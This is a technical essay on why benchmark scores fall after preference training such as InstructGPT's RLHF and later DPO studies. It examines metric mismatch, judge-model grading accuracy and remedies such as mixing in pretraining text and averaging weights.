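With no examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored about 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, and 14 to 15 points below it on DROP and translation. It scored 14 points higher than GPT-3 on RTE. Its accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative was almost the same as GPT-3's.

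The difference between the SFT and PPO columns includes more than the effect of reinforcement learning, because the PPO models started from different SFT models. Those in the table had trained on the labelers' example answers for 16 passes, while those used to start PPO had trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

The paper also gives ROUGE-L scores for summaries, but they are unusable. It lists the same twelve numbers for news articles and Reddit posts, so at least one of the two rows is almost certainly a mistake.

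For tasks with a written answer, the researchers set the temperature to 0, so that the model always chose the most probable next token, and kept only the text before the first line break. This cut helps a base model, which often answers a question and then invents the next one. It can hurt a model that puts something before its answer. In one prompt, a labeler asked for a shopping list from a recipe. InstructGPT began with the line "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes" and then listed the ingredients. GPT-3 wrote only a baking instruction. A person would see that only InstructGPT had produced a list, but the cut would remove that list and leave both answers useless.

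Another of these prompts gave a news report on the death of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by questions. The table below applies the SQuAD rules to two of these questions. The reference answer to the first is "the Supreme Court", and the reference answer to the second is the sentence Ginsburg dictated.

| Question | GPT-3's answer | F1 | InstructGPT's answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
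| Who announced her death? | Chief Justice John Roberts | 0.00 | The Supreme Court announced Ginsburg's death | 0.57 |
| What was her statement to her granddaughter? | The exact quotation | 1.00 | A plea to the president not to replace her before his term ended | 0.13 |

GPT-3 got one question wrong and answered the other with a quotation, for an average F1 score of 0.50. InstructGPT answered that first question correctly but paraphrased the answer to the other, for an average of 0.35. F1 penalizes the paraphrase too heavily, but the quotation is also the better answer, which shows that a single answer can be worse in both form and quality.

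### Form, prompting or lost ability

Ouyang and colleagues did not test why the scores fell. Their table supports some inferences, but none of them is conclusive.

The SFT model's results on DROP suggest that it kept the ability to do the task and that its low zero-shot score came from the form of its answers or from the prompt. With an instruction alone, it scored 11.7 points below GPT-3, but with examples it scored slightly above it. The examples raised GPT-3's score by about 8 points and the SFT model's by 20. Four example passages would be unlikely to restore a lost ability to find and compare numbers, but they could easily teach the model that the answer should be three words long. The labelers' demonstrations, which the SFT model had learned to imitate, were longer than that, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 39 for prompts from customers. The scores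 don't show whether the zero-shot answers were right but wordy (metric mismatch) or wrong until the examples made the task clear (an elicitation failure).

The prompts may also explain why the SFT model lost less on SQuADv2 than on DROP. Unlike the DROP template, the SQuADv2 template can include earlier questions about the same passage and their answers, so even a zero-shot prompt could show the model what a short answer looks like.

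Examples did much less for the PPO model. On SQuADv2 they raised its score by 8 points, but they raised GPT-3's by 5, and the PPO model remained about 18 points behind. It is worth working out how much extra wording would explain this. If an answer contains a reference of $n$ words and $m$ other words, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{2n + m}$$

If the PPO model gave the same answers as GPT-3 but added two words to each three-word answer, it would lose about a quarter of its score, enough to explain the fall from 69.8 to 52.0. But the model would have had to keep adding words after seeing four passages with bare answers, which the SFT model apparently did not do on DROP. The labelers' instructions for the final evaluations also treated repeating information from the question as a fault. Wordiness alone is therefore a poor explanation, although reinforcement learning might have made the habit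 strong enough to survive a few examples.

Some of the loss could come from hedging. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question that had one clear answer. They suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. An answer like that loses F1 because it is long, but it is also less useful, so a fairer metric should still mark it down.

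Extra words probably don't explain the lower translation scores. BLEU is based on the share of the output's n-grams that match a reference translation, and adding words lowers that share roughly in proportion to the output's length. If the PPO model had kept GPT-3's translations and only added to them, it would have needed about 60% more words to fall from 38.9 to 24.2. That is a lot to add to single sentences, especially when the test discards everything after a line break. Bad translations would lower BLEU, but so would freer wording of the same quality, or an opening remark on its own line, which would cause the test to discard the translation that followed.

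Among the GPT-3 models, larger ones always did better on SQuADv2, QuAC and translation. Among the PPO models, the 175B model scored below the 6B model on all three, with or without examples. This suggests that the 175B PPO model had not simply forgotten French, since a model 29 times the size probably doesn't know less French after the same kind of training. Something about the form of its answers or its response to the prompt is a more natural explanation. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have changed the largest model more.

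HellaSwag scores depend on the probabilities a model assigns to four given endings, so wordiness cannot affect them. The PPO model's accuracy was still 3.8 points lower than GPT-3's. With 10,042 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in the table that preference training changed more than the way the model wrote its answers.

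The fall in score on this test is weaker evidence that the model had lost common sense. Some of the test's endings are in clumsy English, such as "a person surf on the waves created by the boat". If training made polished prose more probable, it could lower the rank of a clumsy but correct ending. The fall is also small compared with the falls on tests where the model wrote its own answers.

The gains should be interpreted with the same caution. GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy on RTE was 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The preference-trained models may have become better at recognizing when a question needs a yes-or-no answer without becoming better at reasoning about passages. RTE has only 277 questions, so the standard error of the 14-point gain is about four points.

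On customers' prompts where the answer should use only a supplied text, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. This indirect evidence makes a severe, general decline in reading ability unlikely. But an answer can be incomplete or wrong without containing made-up information, and the customers' tasks differed from those in SQuADv2 and DROP.

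The paper reports no human grading of the answers to SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC or of the translations, although the researchers released the models' outputs, so others could do it. (Other researchers did later grade a newer InstructGPT model's answers to a different set of questions.)

The researchers did use human ratings for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The automated metric, which relies on models trained to judge whether answers are true and informative, had overstated the preference-trained models' gains. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, it scored GPT-3 at 25%, the PPO model at 75% and PPO-ptx at 69%. The paper's acknowledgments thank Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out the problem. Based on the human ratings, Ouyang and colleagues called the improvement "small but significant". In the preprint's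 introduction, they nevertheless wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the conference version.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

Whatever the cause of the lower scores, the researchers found a way to recover much of the loss. They added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

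The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second part, which gives PPO-ptx its name, rewards the model for assigning a high probability to passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. At each step the researchers computed an update for each part, multiplied the pretraining update by $\gamma = 27.8$, and added the two. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time.

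To choose $\gamma$, they tried a range of values on the 1.3B model. Values of 20 or more restored its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher values lowered the reward somewhat, but labelers' ratings were not sensitive to the exact value.

The researchers also tested a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3B model. They removed the pretraining term, measured the penalty against GPT-3, and raised $\beta$ from the default of 0.02 to as high as 2.0. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

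A $\beta$ of 2.0 severely restricts the model, since one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by only 1.65. The labelers' preferences could hardly influence the model's answers, yet its scores still did not return to GPT-3's level.

The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares probabilities only for answers to the customers' prompts, few of which resemble a SQuADv2 passage or a French sentence. A model can therefore stay close to GPT-3 on requests for stories and advertisements but move away from it on other kinds of text. The pretraining term applies to a broad sample of GPT-3's training text. Ouyang and colleagues similarly concluded that the pretraining data was critical for fixing the regressions.

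PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss. With examples in the prompt, it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP. With instructions alone, it still scored 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP, about the same as the SFT model. Its translation scores remained three to five points below GPT-3's. In a run of the 1.3B model with twice the usual amount of reinforcement learning, the SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and slowly dropped to slightly below them.

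The recovery is equally consistent with metric mismatch, elicitation failure and a real loss of abilities that the old text restored. Web text contains quizzes with short answers and plain translations, so training on it would make a model more likely to write in that form. Its scores would then rise even if its abilities had never changed. PPO-ptx's HellaSwag score, which was higher than GPT-3's, does not settle the question either, because HellaSwag tests how well a model can tell which text comes next, and the added term trains that skill.

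### Whether the lost points mattered to users

On customers' prompts, labelers liked the PPO model about as much as the PPO-ptx model, which adds a pretraining term. Yet the two models' scores on SQuADv2 were 18 points apart when the prompt included examples. The public scores were therefore a poor guide to which model to choose for these customers.

Ouyang and colleagues argued more broadly that public datasets do not reflect how people use language models. The creators of such datasets prefer tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, while most of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

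The InstructGPT paper compared InstructGPT with 175B GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public datasets with instructions added to each task. Each model was trained on about a million examples, and the reward model was used to pick the best version. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Against the SFT baseline, the FLAN and T0 models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons, respectively, while InstructGPT won 73%. Training GPT-3 on the public tasks alone would therefore have produced a worse product for OpenAI's customers.

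The form of the answers may have affected this comparison too. Many of the public datasets have answers of a word or a short phrase, and a model trained on them would probably answer customers just as briefly. Labelers may have marked such answers down for being curt, even when they were correct, which would be the same mismatch in reverse.

The usage figures are also limited because OpenAI collected prompts only from the Playground and did not use data from customers who had built its models into their products. Such a customer might send a model thousands of documents to classify or search for facts, whereas someone trying it out on a web page may well ask for a story. The customer's requests would not appear in these percentages. Translation is hard to identify in the figures too. The paper classes one example of it as rewriting, which accounts for 6.6% of the prompts, and more than 96%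 of the data was in English.

InstructGPT's losses on public datasets matter even if people rarely use it for those tasks. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that these datasets contain a kind of instruction that they would like models to handle, and that the most broadly capable model would train on both kinds of data. They also described the alignment tax as a loss on tasks "that we may care about", and warned that it gives people a reason to use models that are less aligned but more capable. They added that PPO-ptx did not remove the regressions completely and could bring back undesirable behavior from the pretraining data.

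OpenAI was less careful in its announcement, where it said it did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests. A drop from 27.5 to 15.2 on DROP is a compromise by that measure, even if much of it disappears when the prompt includes examples. Later in the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged this alignment tax and explained that customers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes a model worse at tasks they care about. Customers received updated versions of the models, trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method, so the published scores do not describe them exactly.

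## Correct answers marked wrong: InstructGPT on open-domain questions

The InstructGPT paper left open whether the lower-scoring answers were actually worse. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded by hand the answers of a newer InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, on a different test.

Open-domain questions come without a passage that contains the answer. The researchers used NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions people had typed into Google, with short reference answers. They sampled 301 of its 3,610 test questions and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten were conventional systems that search Wikipedia and had been trained on similar questions and answers. The other two were text-davinci-003 with a zero-shot prompt and the same model with a few-shot prompt, both answering without searching for text. The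 few-shot prompt began with 64 questions and answers from the benchmark's training data.

The systems gave 1,490 distinct answers, and two annotators judged whether each was correct. They saw only the question and the answer, not which system had written it or whether it was a reference answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers, mostly because the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third annotator settled those. The blinding matters because the annotators were the paper's own authors.

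| System | Exact match | F1 | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% |
| EMDR² (best by exact match) | 53.2% | 62.6 | 73.1% |
| DPR (worst by human judgment) | 45.9% | 52.3 | 58.8% |

Zero-shot InstructGPT ranked last by exact match, 33 points behind DPR, but human judges scored it 13 points ahead of DPR. The two rankings of all 12 systems had a Kendall's tau of only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Few-shot InstructGPT ranked first by human judgment, but it led EMDR² by only eight questions, too few to establish which is better.

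To see why the ranking went wrong, it helps to separate a system's true accuracy $a$ from the metric's errors. If a metric rejects a share $f$ of the right answers and accepts a share $p$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{score} = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,p$$

Exact match accepts very few wrong answers, so $p$ is close to zero. Judged against human ratings, the share of right answers it rejected, $f$, was about 82% for zero-shot InstructGPT, 55% for few-shot InstructGPT and 27% for EMDR². If $f$ had been the same for every system, exact match would have understated their accuracy but still ranked them correctly.

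Both InstructGPT rows use the same model parameters. Showing the model the expected format raised exact match by 21 points but human-judged accuracy by only 4. Most of the exact-match gain therefore came from the form of the answers, which is metric mismatch. The 4-point gain in human-judged accuracy, or 13 questions, may reflect a small elicitation failure, but it could also be chance.

### Which right answers failed

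Kamalloo and colleagues examined the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. One was "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", where the reference was "1995". Another was "Jicheng", given as a former name of Beijing, which failed because the reference list had only "Peking". A third was "Mestizos", which correctly named the largest ethnic group in Mexico but failed because the reference was incorrectly given as "K'iche".

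Only the Jordan answer failed because of its length. Answers like it, which contain the reference answer within an explanatory sentence, made up 10% of the 493 failures. About half of the failures restated a reference answer in different words. Another 21% were responses to questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference answer. The rest mostly came from ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

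Many of these problems affect every system. When people regraded the answers, the ten conventional systems gained 18 points on average, but zero-shot InstructGPT gained 59. The difference of about 40 points distorts a comparison between them.

The human figures also depend on how strict people are about detail. For the date when the 50th star was added to the US flag, Kamalloo and colleagues counted both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as valid. The annotation guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of judge models, allow any amount of harmless extra wording but count "December" as wrong when the answer is "December 20". Some answers that Kamalloo and colleagues accepted would fail under that rule.

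### What this can explain about RLHF

Kamalloo and colleagues compared different systems and did not test InstructGPT's base model or an SFT model, so they had no comparison of one model before and after RLHF. Their result shows how large metric mismatch can be, but not that it caused any particular regression. Unlike a base model, the conventional systems had also learned the benchmark's preferred form of answer from its training data, so the 40-point gap is probably larger than the gap between InstructGPT and its own base model would be.

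A model can score well below another on an overlap metric, even with examples in the prompt, without giving worse answers. In the study's NQ-Open test, InstructGPT's F1 was still 12 points below EMDR²'s after 64 examples, although people judged its answers at least as accurate. The preference-trained model also stayed well behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2 with examples in the prompt, but the NQ-Open result makes that gap weaker evidence of a real loss.

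### What looser rules let through

The simplest remedy is to accept any answer that contains a reference answer. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, applied this rule to text-davinci-003 on 3,020 questions from the same source as NQ-Open. The model scored 50.7% under the rule and 65.5% with human graders. This 15-point gap is much smaller than the 59 points under exact match, though the two studies used different questions and grading standards. Kamalloo and colleagues also found a smaller gap on an older dataset whose references are search patterns that allow for variations in wording. Human judgment raised accuracy there by 10 points on average, compared with 24 on NQ-Open.

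Kamalloo and colleagues also tried three methods that compare meanings. One was BEM, a small classifier trained to recognize equivalent answers. The other two used InstructGPT and GPT-4 as judges, giving them the question, a reference and the answer. All three methods accepted most of the right answers that exact match had rejected, but they also accepted wrong ones. Of the 86 zero-shot InstructGPT answers that people had marked wrong, 47 contained unattributable claims, which have no source to support them.

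| Method | Right answers still rejected (of 493) | Unattributable answers accepted (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 217 | 18 |
| InstructGPT as judge | 149 | 30 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 137 | 9 |

The InstructGPT judge rejected fewer correct answers than BEM but accepted more wrong ones, and the effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. It scored the zero-shot answers at 77.1% and the few-shot answers at 67.8%, while people rated the few-shot answers higher. The zero-shot answers tended to be long and include extra information, which left more room for fabrication and may have made them more convincing. The answers also came from an InstructGPT model, so the judge may have shared some of the factual errors behind them. GPT-4 made fewer errors of both kinds as a judge, which shows that a better judge can accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones.

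Whether an answer is wrong can depend on how the question is read. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson. Kamalloo and colleagues counted this as wrong because he won in 1976, but the award was for a 1975 film, so some people would accept the answer.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with length. Their GPT-3.5 judge agreed with human graders on 93.6% of the short answers from a conventional system but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long ones. A second person agreed with the graders on more than 95% of answers from either system, and even the simple containment rule agreed with them on 82.3% of Bing Chat's. If training makes a model's answers longer, a judge that makes more errors on long answers is a poor choice for comparing the model before and after training.

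### Recall and unsupported additions

A token-based rule can also ignore extra words. Recall, one of the two parts of F1, does this, and *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tested it on its own. Four graduate students graded 1,200 answers from four models that had been given passages containing the answer. They judged 961 correct, but only 22% of those counted as correct under exact match. The rank correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.27 for exact match, 0.47 for F1, 0.60 for recall and 0.67 for GPT-4 as a judge.

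The table gives the models' scores on the full set of Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. FiD is a conventional system trained for this test. K-Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that occur in the passage given to the model. It is meant to measure faithfulness, which is whether the passage supports the whole answer.

| Model | Exact match | Recall | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
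| FiD | 46.6 | 54.5 | – |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 59.3 | 69.4 |

GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama-2, both preference-trained, have the highest recall but almost no exact matches. Alpaca, which was trained only to imitate example answers, also has a very low exact-match score relative to its recall. Preference training is therefore not the only stage that can cause this mismatch.

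Like the containment rule, recall gives full credit to an answer that lists every candidate. It also does not penalize false additions. When asked how fast dragonflies fly, GPT-3.5 answered with a cruising speed of 10 to 15 miles per hour, although the passage gave 9.9. The reference answer was in body lengths per second, so the mistake did not affect recall.

The paper concludes that correctness and faithfulness trade off, since Flan-T5 has lower recall than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 but much higher K-Precision. K-Precision may exaggerate this trade-off. It penalizes answers that paraphrase a supported claim, and its correlation with human judgments of faithfulness was only about 0.50. People judged 85% of the models' answers fully supported. Part of Flan-T5's lead could therefore be another mismatch between a metric and human judgment.

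### How well current judge models grade short answers

Judge models have improved since GPT-3.5, but they still depend heavily on having a reference answer. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) measured how often a metric ranked two outputs the same way human graders did, counting ties. On English tasks with short answers, GPT-4 scored 0.93 with references and about 0.68 without them. Without references, it rated answers too highly, especially wrong ones. On long answers, it scored only 0.58 even with references.

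ROUGE-L did almost as well as GPT-4 on the short answers, at 0.90, but many of those tasks asked for a fixed label such as "Plausible". The researchers had also trained their models on example answers, not on preferences. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurately ROUGE-L would grade a chat model that answers in full sentences.

Later studies confirm that judges grade more accurately when given a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with a rule-based checker on mathematics problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model given the reference reached an agreement of 0.97 with the checker, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72 without it. On two sets of harder exam questions, recent judges with references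 agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the reference raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain was automatic, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference.

Judges also do well on answers from recent models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four frontier models. It overstated the share of complete answers for every model by 0.9 to 2.0 points, and most for its own answers, but these errors were similar enough in size that it ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did.

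Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that most of the remaining errors made by a recent judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are rejections of correct answers. The judge saw the question, the references and the answer. Annotators, who did not see the references, looked up the facts for answers that Wang and colleagues had collected. The table gives the results for 384 answers.

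| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Containing a reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Judge with references | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The judge rejected about a fifth of the right answers, largely because the reference lists were incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers that the original reference-based grading marked wrong were factually correct. Their method, FactForm, accepts answers that match a reference and checks the others against facts from Wikipedia. It more than halved the false rejections but accepted more wrong answers. Better references also help. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrected wrong references in SimpleQA, OpenAI's short-answer benchmark, and revised the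 instructions for its judge.

A judge model may also grade by what it has learned instead of the reference when the two conflict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones and asking 13 judge models to grade strictly by the new reference. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests the problem could be worse in GPT-5.2, but it infers this from how the model answers questions, not from how it grades answers.

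A judge can be right to overrule the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts by hand and found one error. The judge had accepted an answer that did not match the reference but was correct under another reading of the question. A judge that overruled the reference "K'iche" in the same way would have graded the answer "Mestizos" correctly.

Measurement invariance also matters for judge models. A judge should have the same error rates on a model's answers before and after the model's preference training. If it does, then by the formula for the score, the measured difference is $(1-f-p)$ times the true one. With the DeepSeek judge's error rates, a real fall of 10 points would be measured as 7.8. But if the new answer style makes the judge reject an additional 5% of the right answers, the score falls by almost 4 points even when accuracy stays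 at 75%. To rule this out, people need to grade a sample of answers from both versions.

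## Losses that remain after the scoring is corrected

Unlike Kamalloo and colleagues, the independent researcher Ye Yuan corrected the scoring and compared the same model before and after preference training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan found both a scoring artifact and a real decline in the same training runs.

### A false collapse and a real one

Yuan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on 862 example answers about company filings. The resulting SFT model was the baseline. Yuan then trained it further with a variant of DPO on 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shorter version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, both answers were calls to software tools, and the rejected call named the wrong tool.

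Training results vary by chance, so Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested the model from each run on three tasks of 160 questions. All three tasks require an exact format because another program would read the output, and two use JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

| Task | What the model has to write | Examples in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | JSON with a company's stock symbol, a filing's section and its date | None |
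| Tool calls | JSON with the name of a tool and its inputs | 171 pairs |
| Routing | One of five labels for the type of request, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE | None |

The scorer sorted every output into one of four categories. It first checked whether a program could read the output, and if not, counted it as a format break. For routing, this meant any output that did not begin with one of the five labels. An output that matched the reference was a pass, one that matched only after conversion to a standard form was a surface-form difference, and anything else was a semantic error. Accuracy was the share of outputs that were passes or surface-form differences. Keeping the categories separate is useful because a surface-form difference is a fault in the strict metric, while a format break can stop the program that receives the output.

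About halfway through training, strict matching gave 0.616 on the extraction task and the corrected scoring gave 0.988, because the model had started to leave out the word "Item" from section names. Such surface-form differences fell from 37% of outputs at that point to 9% at the end. A researcher who relied on strict matching would have reported a collapse followed by a partial recovery, although the model was extracting the right information throughout.

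Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot and wrote the conversion rule in response. A rule written after seeing the results could be too generous, so Yuan finalized it before the main study. Two of the eight runs reused the pilot's seeds, but leaving them out changed none of the study's conclusions.

The same scorer did not rescue routing. It already ignored capitalization and any text after the label, but accuracy still fell by 30 points.

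| Stage of training | Right label | Format break | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 93.8% | – | – |
| After 20 of 180 steps | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| About halfway | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| End | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The format breaks were typically invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Even if all of them counted as correct, final accuracy would be 74.2%, almost 20 points below the baseline. The small recovery in the second half came entirely from fewer format breaks, while the share of wrong labels kept growing.

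A wrong label sends a request to the wrong place, so this is a real failure for anyone using the system. It is less clear what the model had lost. Yuan reports no test of whether worked examples in the prompt would restore the right labels, so an elicitation failure is possible. The model had learned the labels from only 130 examples in the SFT stage, and DPO then adjusted the same small set of added parameters, equal to 0.034% of the model. DPO may have overwritten a recently learned convention without damaging the model's ability to understand requests.

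### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The table gives the final changes in percentage points, each with two 90% confidence intervals. The first reflects variation between training runs, and the second variation between test questions.

| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 |
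| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

A change in score that is not statistically significant does not show that training preserved an ability, though researchers often conclude that it does. An ordinary significance test assumes that there was no change, and a small or noisy experiment seldom provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, even if the loss is real. In the first two of Yuan's eight runs, extraction changed by 0 and −3.12 points. The 90% interval from those two runs alone would be about −11.4 to 8.3 points. The change is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 11 points.

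An equivalence test reverses the assumption. It supposes that the change is at least as large as some stated margin and asks whether the data rule this out. Yuan chose a margin of five points, or eight of the 160 questions, before the main study. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss of five points or more and one against a gain of five points or more. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval across runs is

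$$\bar{\Delta} \pm t_{0.95,7}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{8}}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change, $s$ is the standard deviation of the eight changes, and $t_{0.95,7}$ is about 1.895. For extraction, $s$ was 2.28, so the interval extends 1.53 points either side of −0.55. Yuan required both intervals to lie within the margin, and also at least seven of the eight individual runs. Extraction met all three conditions.

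The model still made worse tool calls than the baseline after the scoring was corrected. Across the eight runs, there were 45 cases in which the model got a question wrong that the baseline had got right, and 28 of them involved the same five questions. A different test set might have contained more or fewer such questions, so the interval across questions is wider and reaches −5.31. Both intervals exclude zero, so the model did get worse, and the loss could exceed five points. In 35 of the 45 cases, the model picked the right tool but gave it the wrong stock symbol, which any scoring method should count as an error because the tool would have looked up the wrong company.

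Yuan admits that the five-point margin was a personal judgment rather than an outside standard. With a margin of two points, extraction would narrowly have failed as well.

The study is also limited to one small model and three tasks on a single subject, and a language model wrote the long preferred answers and their degraded versions. Yuan worked alone, and the dates showing that the analysis plan came first are from Yuan's own computer, because the files became public only in October 2026. Yuan suggests that tasks suffer most when their answers look least like the preferred ones, though three tasks are too few to establish the cause. A bare label is indeed very unlike a 200-word analysis, but the model could still do extraction even though the preference data had no examples of it either. That may be because extraction involved many of the same companies.

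### Recovering scores by averaging weights

A loss in one small model trained on artificial preferences might be a special case. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and a more common kind of training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model, on chatbot conversations, then trained it on HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of human judgments about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model chose the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers.

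As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The reading scores were F1 on SQuAD and DROP, and the translation scores were BLEU, the same metrics on which InstructGPT had lost points. The falls may therefore reflect both worse answers and a change in answer style.

Lin and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the loss, including stopping early and penalizing changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These methods worked but also lowered the reward. The best compromise was usually the simplest method, which averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

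$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the SFT model's weights, $\theta$ is the preference-trained model's weights, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Averaging the weights needs no further training. On two of three benchmarks, it also did better than mixing in pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data.

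Lin and colleagues then refined the method by dividing the model's layers into three blocks and choosing a separate $\alpha$ for each. With an average $\alpha$ of 0.2, this raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4 itself, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and the paper does not list the SFT model's scores alongside them, so it is unclear how much of the original loss they recovered.

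The recovery shows that at least part of the fall in scores was avoidable. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the eight layers nearest the input, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose, which could not happen if every gain in reward required a fixed loss in benchmark scores. They accept that their method does not fully eliminate the alignment tax. As with PPO-ptx, the recovery does not show whether the preference-trained model had kept its abilities, because averaging can bring back both the SFT model's abilities and its way of writing answers.

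### How the preference data changes the loss

Kim and colleagues used the helpfulness part of the same dataset, about 44,000 pairs, to train a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta had already tuned this model to follow instructions, so the losses are relative to a finished chat model. They used DPO to train one version on all the pairs, another on a random 5%, and a third on 5% chosen with their selection method. The method avoids pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, pairs for which the model already strongly favors one answer, and pairs that resemble the benchmark material.

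| Test | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
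| Agreement with human preferences | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

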